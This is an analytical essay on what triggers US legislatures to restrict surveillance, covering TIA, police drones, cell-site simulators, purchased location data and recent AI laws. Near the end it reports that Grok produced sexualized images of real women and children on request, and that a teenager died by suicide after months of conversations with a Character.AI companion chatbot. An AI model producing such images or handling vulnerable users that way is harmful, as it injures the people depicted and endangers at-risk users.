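The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988* (1988) states that the Bork article prompted the bill. It also mentions a less publicized incident, in which a lawyer in a custody case asked for a list of every film the husband had rented. The senators had also wanted to protect library records, but the committee dropped that provision because its members could not agree on how it would apply to law enforcement. Congress then acted quickly on the part of the problem that did not involve the police, and the bill passed the committee unanimously and the House by voice vote.

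### Total Information Awareness

In January 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up an office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser. An appeals court had overturned his convictions in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. Through a project called Total Information Awareness (TIA), his office wanted to build software to search financial, travel and communications records for patterns that might precede a terrorist attack.

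The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* reported that a prototype was three to five years away. The 2003 budget included $10 million for the combined system and $137.5 million for all sixteen research projects in the office. Researchers were testing some tools on data that intelligence agencies could already lawfully use, and others on invented data.

In November 2002 the columnist William Safire warned that the Defense Department's Total Information Awareness (TIA) program would collect every purchase, prescription and email. The logo of the office running it, an eye gazing down at the globe, added to the alarm. The ACLU, the Libertarian Party and a conservative foundation wrote jointly to Congress. Early in 2003 Congress made further funding conditional on a detailed report, and that September it cut off the money and closed the office. *Senate Should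 Restore TIA Funding* (2003), by Rosenzweig, Scardaville and Nguyen of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had objected that Congress would be stopping the research before it was complete.

The ban had a large exception. The *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (Congressional Record, 2003) allowed classified counterterrorism tools to continue if agencies used them abroad or only against non-US citizens. Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, But NIMD Lives On* (2003) reported that week that a related research program had also survived.

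### Police drones

In 2012 police departments across the country owned small drones that federal aviation rules kept them from flying, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Police departments wait for FAA clearance to fly drones* (2012). Congress had just told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to open the airspace to drones. A year later the FAA listed only 327 active permits, including permits held by universities and federal agencies, according to the newspaper's *Drones are taking to the skies in the U.S* (2013). But drones were already in the news because of the Obama administration's lethal strikes overseas.

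The ACLU (2013) found that 43 states considered about 96 drone bills that year and eight states passed one. Florida's law, typical of the stricter ones, requires police to get a warrant except in emergencies or terrorist threats, bars courts from admitting illegally gathered evidence, and lets people sue. By late 2014 thirteen states had drone laws and eleven of them required a warrant, according to Brookings' *Drones and aerial surveillance*.

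The Brookings paper opposes these laws. Its best point is that they regulated drones but not aerial surveillance itself, so police could still film the same backyard from a helicopter, usually with better cameras and for longer. It also argues that privacy groups deliberately used public alarm about drones to win laws they could not have won on aerial surveillance in general.

Police use of drones grew after the laws. By May 2018, 599 law enforcement agencies had acquired drones, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Public Safety Drones Update* (2018). Yet only fifteen states required a warrant in 2021, four more than in 2014. Police have since begun sending drones to emergency calls ahead of officers. The FAA issued 976 waivers for this between 2018 and April 2025, and EFF reports it issued more than that in the next ten months.

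### Cell-site simulators and purchased location data

A cell-site simulator, often called a StingRay after one brand, imitates a phone company's antenna so that nearby phones connect to it and identify themselves. Police can use it to find a suspect's phone, but it also picks up the phones of everyone else in the area. For years the FBI required local police to sign agreements not to tell the public, courts or defendants about the devices. A New York judge made the Erie County sheriff's office release its agreement, which let the FBI require the office to seek dismissal of a case rather than reveal how the equipment worked.

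Prosecutors dropped cases for this reason, according to the Cato Institute, so judges had few chances to rule. A Maryland appeals court eventually held that police had violated the Fourth Amendment by using a simulator without a warrant to find a man in an apartment. Illinois and several other states have passed limits on simulator use. In 2022 Cato was still urging Congress to require a warrant.

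Government agencies also buy location data from brokers, who buy it from phone apps that track their users' movements. Some of it is data that the agencies might need a warrant to demand from a phone company. Fog Data Science, a broker that sells to local police, has claimed to hold billions of data points on more than 250 million devices. Officials argue that anyone can buy the data, that users agreed to share it, and that it contains no names. Friedman and Citron reply that buyers can easily identify the people in the data, and that it would be of little use to agencies if they couldn't.

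In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to ban such purchases without a warrant, but the bill did not become law. Advocates had hoped to attach the ban to the renewal of Section 702 that month, according to The Intercept's *Congress Has a Chance to Rein In Police Use of Surveillance Tech*, but Congress renewed Section 702 without it. The renewal deadline drew attention to the purchases but did not give critics enough leverage to get the ban passed.

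### How to judge the cells

Each cell in the table below describes the situation before the legislature acted, or up to December 2026 if it has not acted.

Scandal and leak are defined as before. A case counts as only "partly" a scandal if officials disputed the facts or could call the practice routine, or if critics had only a plan to object to. Salience is high if national coverage lasted for months, medium if it lasted for weeks or came in bursts, and low otherwise. Scale is broad if the practice covered more than about a million people.

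Victims count if the press had named them. The column for organized opponents covers agencies, police groups and companies that fought the limits. There is no column for privacy groups because they campaigned for limits in almost every episode. A forced decision is either a court ruling that took a power away or the date a power expired.

TIA is one of the harder cases to classify. Nobody had misused it, because it did not exist yet, but its aims and its director alarmed people, so it rates "partly" for scandal. The Pentagon had described the project openly, so there was no leak. No court ruling or expiring statute forced Congress to decide. But a research program needs new money every year, and critics could attach their ban to the defense bill that funded it, which Congress has to pass anyway. TIA therefore also rates "partly" for a forced decision.

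The first press report on the NSA's collection of phone records, in 2006, counts as a leak because its sources disclosed a classified program. The case rates "partly" on scandal because the phone companies denied the report, and "medium" on salience because coverage was brief. There were no named victims because no customer could prove that the agency had their records. Congress had just renewed Section 215, so nothing forced it to act, and it passed no law.

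| Episode | Scandal | Leak | Salience | Scale | Named victims | Organized opponents of limits | Forced decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps, 1968 | Minor | No | Low | Narrow | No | Yes | Court | Mixed law |
| Intelligence wiretaps, 1978 | Yes | Yes | High | Broad | Yes | Partly | Partly (court) | Restricting law |
| Email, 1986 | No | No | Low | Narrow | No | No | No | Restricting law |
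| Video rentals, 1988 | Yes | No | Medium | Broad | Yes | No | No | Restricting law |
| TIA, 2003 | Partly | No | High | Not yet built | No | Yes | Partly (budget) | Restricting law |
| NSA phone records, 2006 | Partly | Yes | Medium | Broad | No | Yes | No | None |
| Warrantless wiretaps, 2005–08 | Yes | Yes | High | Unknown | No | Yes | Court, deadline | Authorizing law |
| Biometrics in Illinois, 2008 | No | No | Low | Unknown | No | No | No | Restricting law |
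| Section 702 renewal, 2012 | No | No | Low | Broad | No | Yes | Deadline | Authorizing law |
| Police drones, states, 2013–14 | No | No | High | Narrow | No | Weak | No | Restricting laws in 13 states |
| Hemisphere, since 2013 | Partly | No | Low | Broad | No | Yes | No | None |
| NSA phone records, 2013–15 | Yes | Yes | High | Broad | No | Yes | Court, deadline | Restricting law |
| Cell-site simulators | Partly | No | Low | Unknown | No | Yes | Partly (court) | None from Congress |
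| Face recognition, Congress | Yes | Partly | Medium | Broad | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Face recognition, San Francisco, 2019 | No | No | Medium | Not in use | No | Weak | No | Restricting law |
| Purchased location data | Partly | No | Low | Broad | No | Yes | No | None from Congress |
| Plate readers, states, to 2024 | No | No | Low | Broad | Few | Yes | No | Laws in under half the states |
| Plate readers, states, 2025–26 | Yes | No | High | Broad | Yes | Yes | No | Laws in a few more states |
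| Section 702, 2026 | No | No | Low | Broad | No | Yes | Deadline | Authority lapsed |

### With and without each trigger

Eight of the nineteen episodes ended in a law that mainly restricted surveillance. A trigger necessary for such a law would be present in all eight, and a sufficient one would be absent from the other eleven. The counts below include only full matches, not those marked "partly".

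| Condition | Episodes with it | Of those, ended in a restricting law | Restricting laws without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandal | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Leak | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| High salience | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Broad scale | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| Named victims | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Forced decision | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Weak or no organized opponents of limits | 5 | 5 | 3 |

None of the four candidate triggers is necessary or sufficient. Salience does best, but half of the restricting laws passed without much of it.

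The clearest pattern is in the last row. All five episodes with little organized opposition ended in a restricting law, whether or not there was a scandal. Opposition to the 1986 email law had also disappeared by the time it passed. The Senate Judiciary Committee lists the Justice Department among the law's supporters, along with the Chamber of Commerce and more than twenty national organizations.

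When organized opponents fought the limits and nothing forced a decision, legislatures mostly left the technology alone. In the six episodes where this happened, the only laws passed were scattered state laws on plate readers. Some of those are strict, as Washington and Connecticut showed in 2026, so restrictive laws are possible despite organized opposition. Regan and Culpepper would both expect this pattern, though neither would expect scandal to matter as little as it does here.

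### Why scale fails

Three of the eleven broad episodes ended in a restricting law, a lower share than for the table as a whole. Of the five episodes in which the tool was small, unbuilt or not in use, four ended in a restricting law, and the fifth, the wiretap law of 1968, did so in part.

The state laws of 2013 are the best test, because the same legislatures met in the same year and the ACLU was campaigning on both technologies. Drones had far fewer users than the other technology but attracted more laws. They later spread to hundreds of departments, but the number of states requiring a warrant barely changed.

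A likely reason is that as more departments adopt a tool, more people defend it. When few departments own it, they lose little from a limit. Once hundreds depend on it, their chiefs and unions will testify that the limit would let criminals go free. Legislators can also put off dealing with a growing network from one year to the next. Causation partly runs the other way, since strict rules keep ordinary wiretaps rare, but that can't explain drones, which multiplied even with laws restricting them.

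Scale may still matter indirectly by making each abuse more alarming, as it did with plate readers. But even then legislatures respond to the abuse, and none of the restrictive laws in the table resulted from growth alone.

### Attention without direction

The warrantless wiretapping exposed in 2005 and the phone records collection exposed in 2013 match on nearly every factor. Both involved a leak, a scandal, high salience, organized defenders, an adverse ruling and a deadline. Yet Congress mostly authorized the wiretapping and restricted the phone records collection.

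After a leak, both critics and the officials who face lawsuits may want a law, as in France and Britain. The leak itself does not determine which group wins.

Congress's beliefs about whether the programs worked probably influenced which ones it kept. Friedman and Citron argue that members from both sides accepted the value of the foreign wiretapping that became Section 702, whereas official reviewers doubted that the phone records program had accomplished much. They offer this as a reason why Congress kept Section 702, the more intrusive program, which collects what people say. TIA also fits this explanation, since it had no results to show. But agencies control most of the evidence about what works, which weakens the explanation. Friedman and Citron complain that officials declassify selected successes of Section 702 instead of giving a systematic account.

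### Friedman and Citron's thesis

Friedman and Citron argue more broadly that Congress rejects indiscriminate collection of Americans' data when it has to confront it. Their history starts with hearings in 1974, when Senator Ervin complained that agencies could cite explicit statutory authority for only about a sixth of 858 federal data banks. They find the same objections in the Church Committee's work, in the Senate's 95 to 0 vote against TIA, and in the USA FREEDOM Act, which passed the House 338 to 88 and the Senate 67 to 32.

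They use these episodes to derive rules they think should also bind the police. The public should know that a program exists, a legislature should authorize it, and evidence should show that it works. Officials should need some suspicion before they look up a person, and a court should confirm that suspicion where possible.

The thesis is a poor forecast of what happens after exposure. In nine episodes, indiscriminate collection in the United States became public: the telegrams of the 1970s, TIA, the NSA's phone records in 2006 and again in 2013, Hemisphere, cell-site simulators, face recognition, purchased location data and plate readers. Congress legislated against three of them.

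Friedman and Citron do not claim otherwise, because their thesis covers only cases in which Congress acted. It holds up well in those cases. The main exception is Section 702, which they explain by its foreign targets, national security purpose, accepted value and many safeguards. But the thesis then becomes hard to refute, because it counts not only bans as rejection but also laws that authorize collection with safeguards, which it treats as rejecting unregulated collection. Only a law that approved bulk collection with no rules would clearly contradict it.

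Their history also includes a failure predictable from the table. Congress let law enforcement agencies exempt their databases from the Privacy Act of 1974, partly because members expected to pass a separate law for those databases. The Justice and Treasury departments and other agencies opposed the bills for that law. The bills died, and no ruling or deadline forced Congress to revive them.

They argue that "sunshine, sunsets, and judicial decisions" finally moved Congress in 2015, and they want courts to push legislatures to act by hinting at what the Constitution may require. Massachusetts's highest court did this in 2020. It ruled that police had not violated a drug dealer's rights by using scans from four license plate readers on two bridges, but warned that a denser network could amount to a search. By 2024 the legislature had considered bills but passed none. Police had no reason to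 ask for a law because the warning left them with all their powers.

### What the table cannot settle

The comparison covers only nineteen episodes, and changing one cell would alter several of the counts. The episodes also overlap, since the same NSA program appears twice and Section 702 three times. Anyone who fills in the cells knows how each episode ended, so they may be quicker to see a scandal where a law followed. A fairer method would have someone judge the triggers without knowing the outcomes.

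Selection bias is a bigger problem, because we know about these episodes only after somebody exposed them, sued over them or passed a law. A list made from public information in 2012 would have omitted Hemisphere and the DEA's bulk collection of phone records. Programs that are still secret have had no leak, no public scandal and probably no law. Including them would make exposure look more important than it does here. The comparison also omits harmless tools that nobody complained about, which legislatures may have been right to ignore.

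Lawmakers also create some of the public attention that seems to move them. Simpson raised the Bork article at a hearing followed nationwide. In March 2013 Senator Rand Paul held the Senate floor for nearly thirteen hours to protest the government's drone policy, while state legislatures were considering their drone bills. Politicians' interest therefore produced some of the attention in the high-salience rows, and the count of four restricting laws in six cases probably overstates the effect of public attention alone.

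## Statistics, experiments and surveys on legislative attention

Nineteen episodes are too few for statistical tests, but other researchers have used larger samples. They have matched thousands of complaints about federal agencies to hearings, searched decades of speeches in Congress, and emailed thousands of state legislators in randomized trials. Few of them studied surveillance, and most measured the early steps of scrutiny, when a subject gets a hearing or a legislator's interest. Their results help explain what gets attention more than which laws follow.

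### Which problems get a hearing

A list of hearings omits the problems Congress ignored, so it cannot show why Congress ignored them. Feinstein (2017), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, instead started with a list of problems that Congress could have taken up, made up of 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies from 1991 to 2012. About 80 percent came from the agencies' inspectors general and most of the rest from editorials in *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Feinstein then checked whether a committee held a hearing on the same agency and the same type of problem within a year.

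Hearings were most likely when the political views of the committee, the full chamber and the agency made the threat of a new law credible. A committee can call a hearing but cannot pass a law by itself. If its chairman is friendlier to an agency than most of the House is, a hearing could lead to a bill that the committee opposes, so the chairman may prefer not to hold one. On this account, scrutiny of a surveillance program depends partly on who chairs one subcommittee, as Johnson also suggested with the story of Edward Boland.

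Hearings had some effect even without legislation. Problems that got a hearing were 18.5 percent less likely to reappear in the next year's criticisms than similar problems that did not.

House committees held 5,202 oversight hearings in those years, and 4,801 of them dealt with a subject that at least one of Feinstein's sources had raised in the previous twelve months. This suggests that committees rarely take up a subject no one has recently raised. But Feinstein sorted problems into only 42 types, so a hearing on one privacy lapse could count as a response to a different one at the same agency. The data also include only problems that an inspector or a newspaper had criticized, so programs that were still secret are missing, as they are from the table of nineteen episodes. Tools used only by local police are missing too.

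McCubbins and Schwartz believed that Congress would rather respond to complaints ("fire alarms") than inspect agencies routinely ("police patrols"). In 2013, Steven Balla and Christopher Deering examined that claim by asking which of these congressional hearings more closely resemble. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) cite their work among several studies showing that committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, despite a lingering belief that they don't. The distinction is hard to apply to inspectors general, who inspect agencies routinely, because a committee that reads their reports is responding to someone else's complaint.

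Robert McGrath's *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control* examines hearings from 1947 to 2006 and finds that committees hold them mainly when they disagree with an agency's policy preferences and can hold them with few resources. Reynolds and Maehr's *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (2023) adds that committees pay less attention to the executive branch when their own party holds the White House. That helps explain why Democrats could hold only a "shadow hearing" on ICE's technology in July 2026.

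Counts of hearings miss much of congressional oversight. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, points out that much of the contact between Congress and agencies happens behind closed doors, and argues that studying only one kind of oversight gives a distorted picture. For example, a count of hearings would miss Senator Wyden's letters about Hemisphere, though they brought out much of what the public knows about the program.

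Thomas Birkland's data from before and after disasters come closest to testing how sudden events affect attention. According to his summary in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, heavier news coverage and greater damage usually went with more attention to the problems an event revealed, but the politics of each field made a substantial difference. These findings are hard to apply to surveillance, because a hurricane's harm can be counted in deaths and dollars, while nobody can put a figure on the harm from a searched database.

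### Half a century of speeches about spies

The largest study of congressional attention to secret programs is Nedal and Schramm's *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress* (2025). They collected about 1.8 million floor speeches from 1945 to 1991 and used software to flag those that mentioned the CIA or intelligence activities. A second program sorted the flagged speeches into ten topics based on which words tended to appear together. One topic was oversight of the intelligence agencies, and they measured attention as that topic's share of all floor speeches in a year.

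The study uses speeches rather than hearings to measure attention because the majority party can block hearings, and because committees with permanent staff hold more of them and intelligence had no such committees until the mid-1970s. Speeches are also public, whereas much committee work on intelligence is not. But counting speeches could understate attention after 1975 if members moved their discussions into the new committees.

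Attention was low for most of the first three decades, with small increases around the creation of the CIA, Senator Mike Mansfield's failed proposals for closer oversight, and the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. It surged in the late 1960s, peaked in 1975, fell, and peaked again in 1987 during the Iran–Contra scandal.

Both peaks and the decline between them fit Johnson's shock theory, but the rest of the curve fits less well. The Bay of Pigs was one of the CIA's most spectacular failures, yet it produced only a small rise. The surge that peaked in 1975 began several years before *The New York Times* revealed the CIA's domestic spying in December 1974. Congress was already more interested in the agencies than it had been for decades when the story appeared, which may be one reason it had such an effect.

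Nedal and Schramm then tested whether congressional attention restrained presidents by comparing it with the start of covert operations to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. When attention was at its 90th percentile, the estimated probability of a new operation in a given country was less than a third of that at the 10th percentile. Divided government had no significant effect, unlike in Reynolds and Maehr's work on oversight in general. Nedal and Schramm avoid strong causal claims based on the statistics alone, and use declassified records to show that officials worried about Congress when planning operations in Angola.

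The same thing seems to have happened to the DEA's phone database in 2013, which officials shut down while Congress was arguing about the NSA. So scrutiny can succeed without producing a law. But this depends on the program being secret. Nedal and Schramm argue that even friendly attention endangers a covert operation, because publicity exposes it. A speech about plate readers doesn't have that effect, because the cameras already stand in view beside the road.

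### How laws spread among the states

Privacy laws can spread quickly when the police have no stake in them. In 2002 California became the first state to require companies to tell people when their data was stolen. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold personal records of about 145,000 people to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. About twenty states passed similar laws that year, and Alabama became the last to do so in 2018. License plate readers have had far worse publicity than ChoicePoint did, but far fewer states responded in 2026 by passing their first law on them.

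The closest statistical work on how such laws spread concerns AI. In *Making AI policy*, an interview by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi describes a study of 181 state AI bills and the votes on them. His data came from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) and ended in 2022, and he says the study is already dated. It probably omits most bills that dealt only with face recognition, because NCSL tracked those on a separate list.

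In that study, states with rising unemployment and inflation passed fewer AI laws. One-party control of the whole government made little apparent difference, although individual votes on consumer protection bills split along party lines. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found that younger, wealthier, Democratic-leaning states lead on AI legislation and that older, poorer and conservative ones do much less.

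Laws limiting plate readers spread differently. Among the early states to adopt them, Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont have some of the oldest populations in the country, and Arkansas and Utah are conservative. This may be because general AI laws appeal to states that favor regulating business, while limits on police cameras also attract people who distrust government.

*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's research center CSMaP, reports that state legislators respond to their constituents, especially politically engaged partisans, and to national politicians. With license plate readers, the influence mostly ran from the states to Congress, since state lawmakers had proposed dozens of bills before Congress took much interest.

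### Emails to legislators

Statistics on past laws cannot separate the effect of a scandal from that of everything else happening at the time, but an experiment can isolate the effect of information, at least in small amounts. In late 2021 the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the country. Each office received one of six messages, assigned at random.

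Each office received a message containing a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only background on the organization. The message also presented AI either as a technological competition between countries or as an ethical problem. One of the stories was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, according to *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024). The researchers then recorded which offices clicked on links to further material, registered for a webinar on AI, or attended it.

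The abstract of *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that legislators' engagement was 34 percent higher with a story and 28 percent higher with expert information than with background alone. The paper concludes that stories and expert information worked equally well. The ethical framing did as well as the competitive one in both parties.

This was a direct test of whether a named victim draws legislators' attention. A story like his does, but no more than a good fact sheet. This agrees with the case histories, in which the press named victims of face recognition errors and their cases led to hearings and bills in Congress but no law.

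The percentages are also relative to a control group that may have barely engaged, so they can make small effects sound large. If 3 percent of the offices that received only background had clicked, a 34 percent increase would bring the figure to about 4 percent. Emails to legislators often go unread. COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* describes five emails on scientific research that went to about 3,000 state legislators in the summer of 2020, and 46 percent of those legislators opened none of them. Clicks are also weak evidence that a legislator will introduce a bill, and even weaker evidence that a law will pass when police unions oppose it.

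Schiff and Schiff also found more engagement in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states with little experience of AI policy. The finding on staff matches McGrath's on Congress, since oversight is easier for a legislature with people to do it. But New Hampshire, which limited plate readers years before most states, pays its legislators $100 a year and gives them very little staff. Legislative capacity may help legislators respond to information without determining whether they pass a strict law.

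Later and related experiments have mostly covered other subjects. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* reports five randomized trials about substance use, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails. The researchers emailed only federal and state lawmakers they had already identified as champions of the issue, so their result in favor of stories may not apply to legislators who don't yet care about it.

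*Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) reports another trial, on childhood adversity, in which subject lines that mentioned economic impact raised email open rates only among Democratic legislators. In the AI study, both parties responded alike, which may be because AI was still a new political subject in 2021.

Adam Zelizer's experiment measured something closer to legislation. Working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, an interview with Zelizer, presents the result as encouraging for people who think evidence can change lawmakers' positions. But the bills were already on the agenda, so the experiment shows how legislators decide about a subject and not how the subject reached them.

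### Do lawmakers follow the public?

Daniel Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024) tested whether changes in one group's attention to AI came before changes in another's. It used 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. More public discussion of AI predicted more discussion by Congress. Public discussion of AI's economic side did so too, but public discussion of its ethics did not.

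One possible reason is that members of Congress were already raising ethics more often than the public was, so they may have had little to follow. About 5 percent of the public's messages on AI concerned ethics, compared with 28 percent of those from Congress. But the evidence on Congress is thin, with fewer than three messages per seat over three years, and people who post about AI on Twitter are not a cross section of voters. Schiff also cautions that such methods can give only limited support to a causal claim.

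Schiff's separate study of federal AI policy, *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, found that policymakers paid little attention to focusing events about social and ethical harm compared with economic and geopolitical ones. They often mentioned ethics in general terms but seldom turned it into specific proposals. Face recognition has fared similarly in Congress.

Legislators' own opinions were not the main obstacle to AI policy, at least early on. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They found broad support for AI policy in both parties, including for some of the more controversial kinds of regulation. With a response rate of about 2 percent, offices that already cared about AI are probably overrepresented, though the respondents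 resembled state legislators as a whole fairly well. The survey also predates ChatGPT. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff think agreement was easier then because neither party had claimed the issue, and became harder once AI got caught up in older partisan disputes and lobbying grew more coordinated.

### Concern and priority

Opinion polls measure both concern and priority. Concern is how worried people are about something, or whether they approve of it. Priority is where it ranks among everything else they care about. A person can say they are very worried about ten issues and then vote based on the price of groceries. Only priority measures salience. Pollsters can measure it by asking people to name the country's most important problem, the question that Baumgartner and colleagues used for crime. A rougher method is to ask how much people have heard about a subject or how closely they follow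 it in the news.

The Pew Research Center has surveyed both public opinion about several of these subjects and public attention to them. It conducted a June 2013 poll with *The Washington Post* within days of Snowden's first disclosures.

| Subject | What people thought | How much attention they paid |
|---|---|---|
| NSA phone records, June 2013 | 56% called the tracking acceptable, 41% unacceptable | 27% followed the news very closely |
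| NSA phone and internet data, January 2014 | 53% disapproved, 40% approved | 8% had heard a lot about Obama's proposed changes |
| Face recognition, 2019 | 59% accepted police use to assess threats in public places | 25% had heard a lot about the technology |
| AI in general, 2025 | 50% were more concerned than excited | 47% had heard a lot about it |

Public opinion turned against the NSA program over those months. In July 2013, 50 percent had approved and 44 percent had disapproved, on a question comparable to the one asked in January 2014. But half the public had heard nothing about the changes Obama announced that January in a televised speech. The table of nineteen episodes rates the salience of this case as high because national coverage lasted for months. These figures suggest that journalists and members of Congress were paying much closer attention than most voters, which helps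 explain why majority disapproval did not produce a law until a court ruling and a deadline arrived in 2015.

How much concern people report also depends on how the question is worded. In another Pew survey from July 2013, describing the data collection as approved by courts raised support by about 12 points. Both defenders and critics of a program can therefore usually cite a poll that supports their view.

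The public supported police use of face recognition more than the city bans might suggest. In a Pew survey from November 2021, 46 percent of adults thought widespread police use would be good for society, 27 percent thought it would be bad, and 27 percent weren't sure. San Francisco and Boston passed their bans in response to organized local groups, not a national majority, and members of Congress who did nothing had little reason to fear voters.

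Plate readers are the one case where national opinion clearly turned during a campaign for limits. In the two YouGov surveys, opposition rose by more than support fell, so the share with no opinion must have dropped from about 22 to 16 percent, which suggests that more people had heard of the cameras. The surveys do not show how many people would change their vote over the issue. Politicians' behavior is better evidence of that, since candidates for governor are unlikely to have campaigned against the cameras in 2026 if they thought no one cared. Still, few legislatures acted, so the polls and the case histories both indicate that high salience alone does not overcome organized police opposition.

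Polls show widespread concern about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in every one. The surveys asked different questions, so the result is unlikely to be due to wording. The comparison includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

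None of these results show how AI ranks as a priority against prices, health care or immigration. Pew's 2025 figures suggest that AI gets much more attention than phone surveillance or face recognition did, so it may be a priority for more people. But a legislator cannot tell from voters' general worry about AI what they want done about any particular use of it. Jacobson and her colleagues cite research in which Democrats, who trust the police less than Republicans do, were more willing to support police uses of AI such as predictive policing.

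## Which uses of AI have drawn laws so far

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but legislators have concentrated on a few particular uses of it. Nearly half of the state AI laws enacted in 2025 dealt with deepfakes, which are AI-made images, videos or recordings that imitate real people. Software that ranks job applicants or flags benefit claims as suspicious also affects millions of people but has drawn far fewer laws.

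### Bills and laws in 2025 and 2026

The totals depend on what counts as an AI law. MultiState.ai's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 state bills and 144 laws in 2025, up from 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 150 laws by searching enacted texts for the phrase "artificial intelligence". *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, counted 159.

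Few of these laws bind the companies that build or use AI. Of the 144 laws MultiState.ai lists, 67 concern deepfakes, and most of those either make it a crime to create or share them or let victims sue. Another 27 contain no mandates and do things like set up a study group, and 22 apply only to government agencies. The remaining 28 set specific requirements for private developers or users, and most of those cover only one profession or purpose.

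State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 but seem to have passed fewer laws. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, counts more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, when most sessions had ended. By the same date in 2025, 39 states had enacted 121.

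Brennen thinks federal pressure may explain some of the drop in the number of states. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to look at withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. But Texas, Nevada, Montana and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which could account for up to four of the ten missing states.

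The subjects of state AI bills changed faster than the number of bills. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), chatbots made up 3.8 percent of the 2025 bills and the most advanced AI models 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for government use and 9.6 percent for employment. A year later, chatbots were the most active subject in state AI policy, with more than 100 bills.

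Congress has discussed AI much more than it has legislated on it. Stanford HAI counts 25 federal AI-related laws from 2016 to 2025, the most of any G20 country, though it warns that a count is a poor measure of significance. Congressional hearings on AI had 18 witnesses in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry supplied 37 percent of the witnesses in the current Congress, up from 13 percent in 2017 and 2018. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). When the news service The Center Square reviewed the bills in 2026, none that would set general rules for AI had left committee.

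### Sexual deepfakes

The main federal law on a harmful use of AI is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including those made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a report.

The Take It Down Act began with a case whose victim was willing to speak publicly. In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, used an app to make fake nude pictures of Berry and several other girls and sent them around their school. Berry's family struggled for months to get the pictures taken down. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, with Berry's support. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote, and the House passed it 409 to 2.

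Congress took 19 months to go from the incident to a law. That was longer than it took after the disclosure of Robert Bork's video rentals, but quick for privacy law. In both cases the practice had hardly any defenders. Digital rights groups worried that the 48-hour rule would push platforms to delete lawful posts, but Meta and Snap supported the bill, and it would not take a tool away from any police agency.

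The European Union has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The Commission's first draft of the amendment to the AI Act, in November 2025, did not include the ban. Lawmakers added it after Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexualized pictures of real women and children at users' request around the turn of the year.

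The same amendment delayed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The high-risk list includes software that ranks job applicants and software that decides who qualifies for public benefits. Lawmakers thus took less than a year to ban a use with a recent scandal, but postponed the rules for less publicized uses on the list.

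### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are programs designed to hold continuing, personal conversations, often in the role of a friend or partner. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October. In January 2025 California state senator Steve Padilla introduced Senate Bill 243, which requires operators to tell users they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

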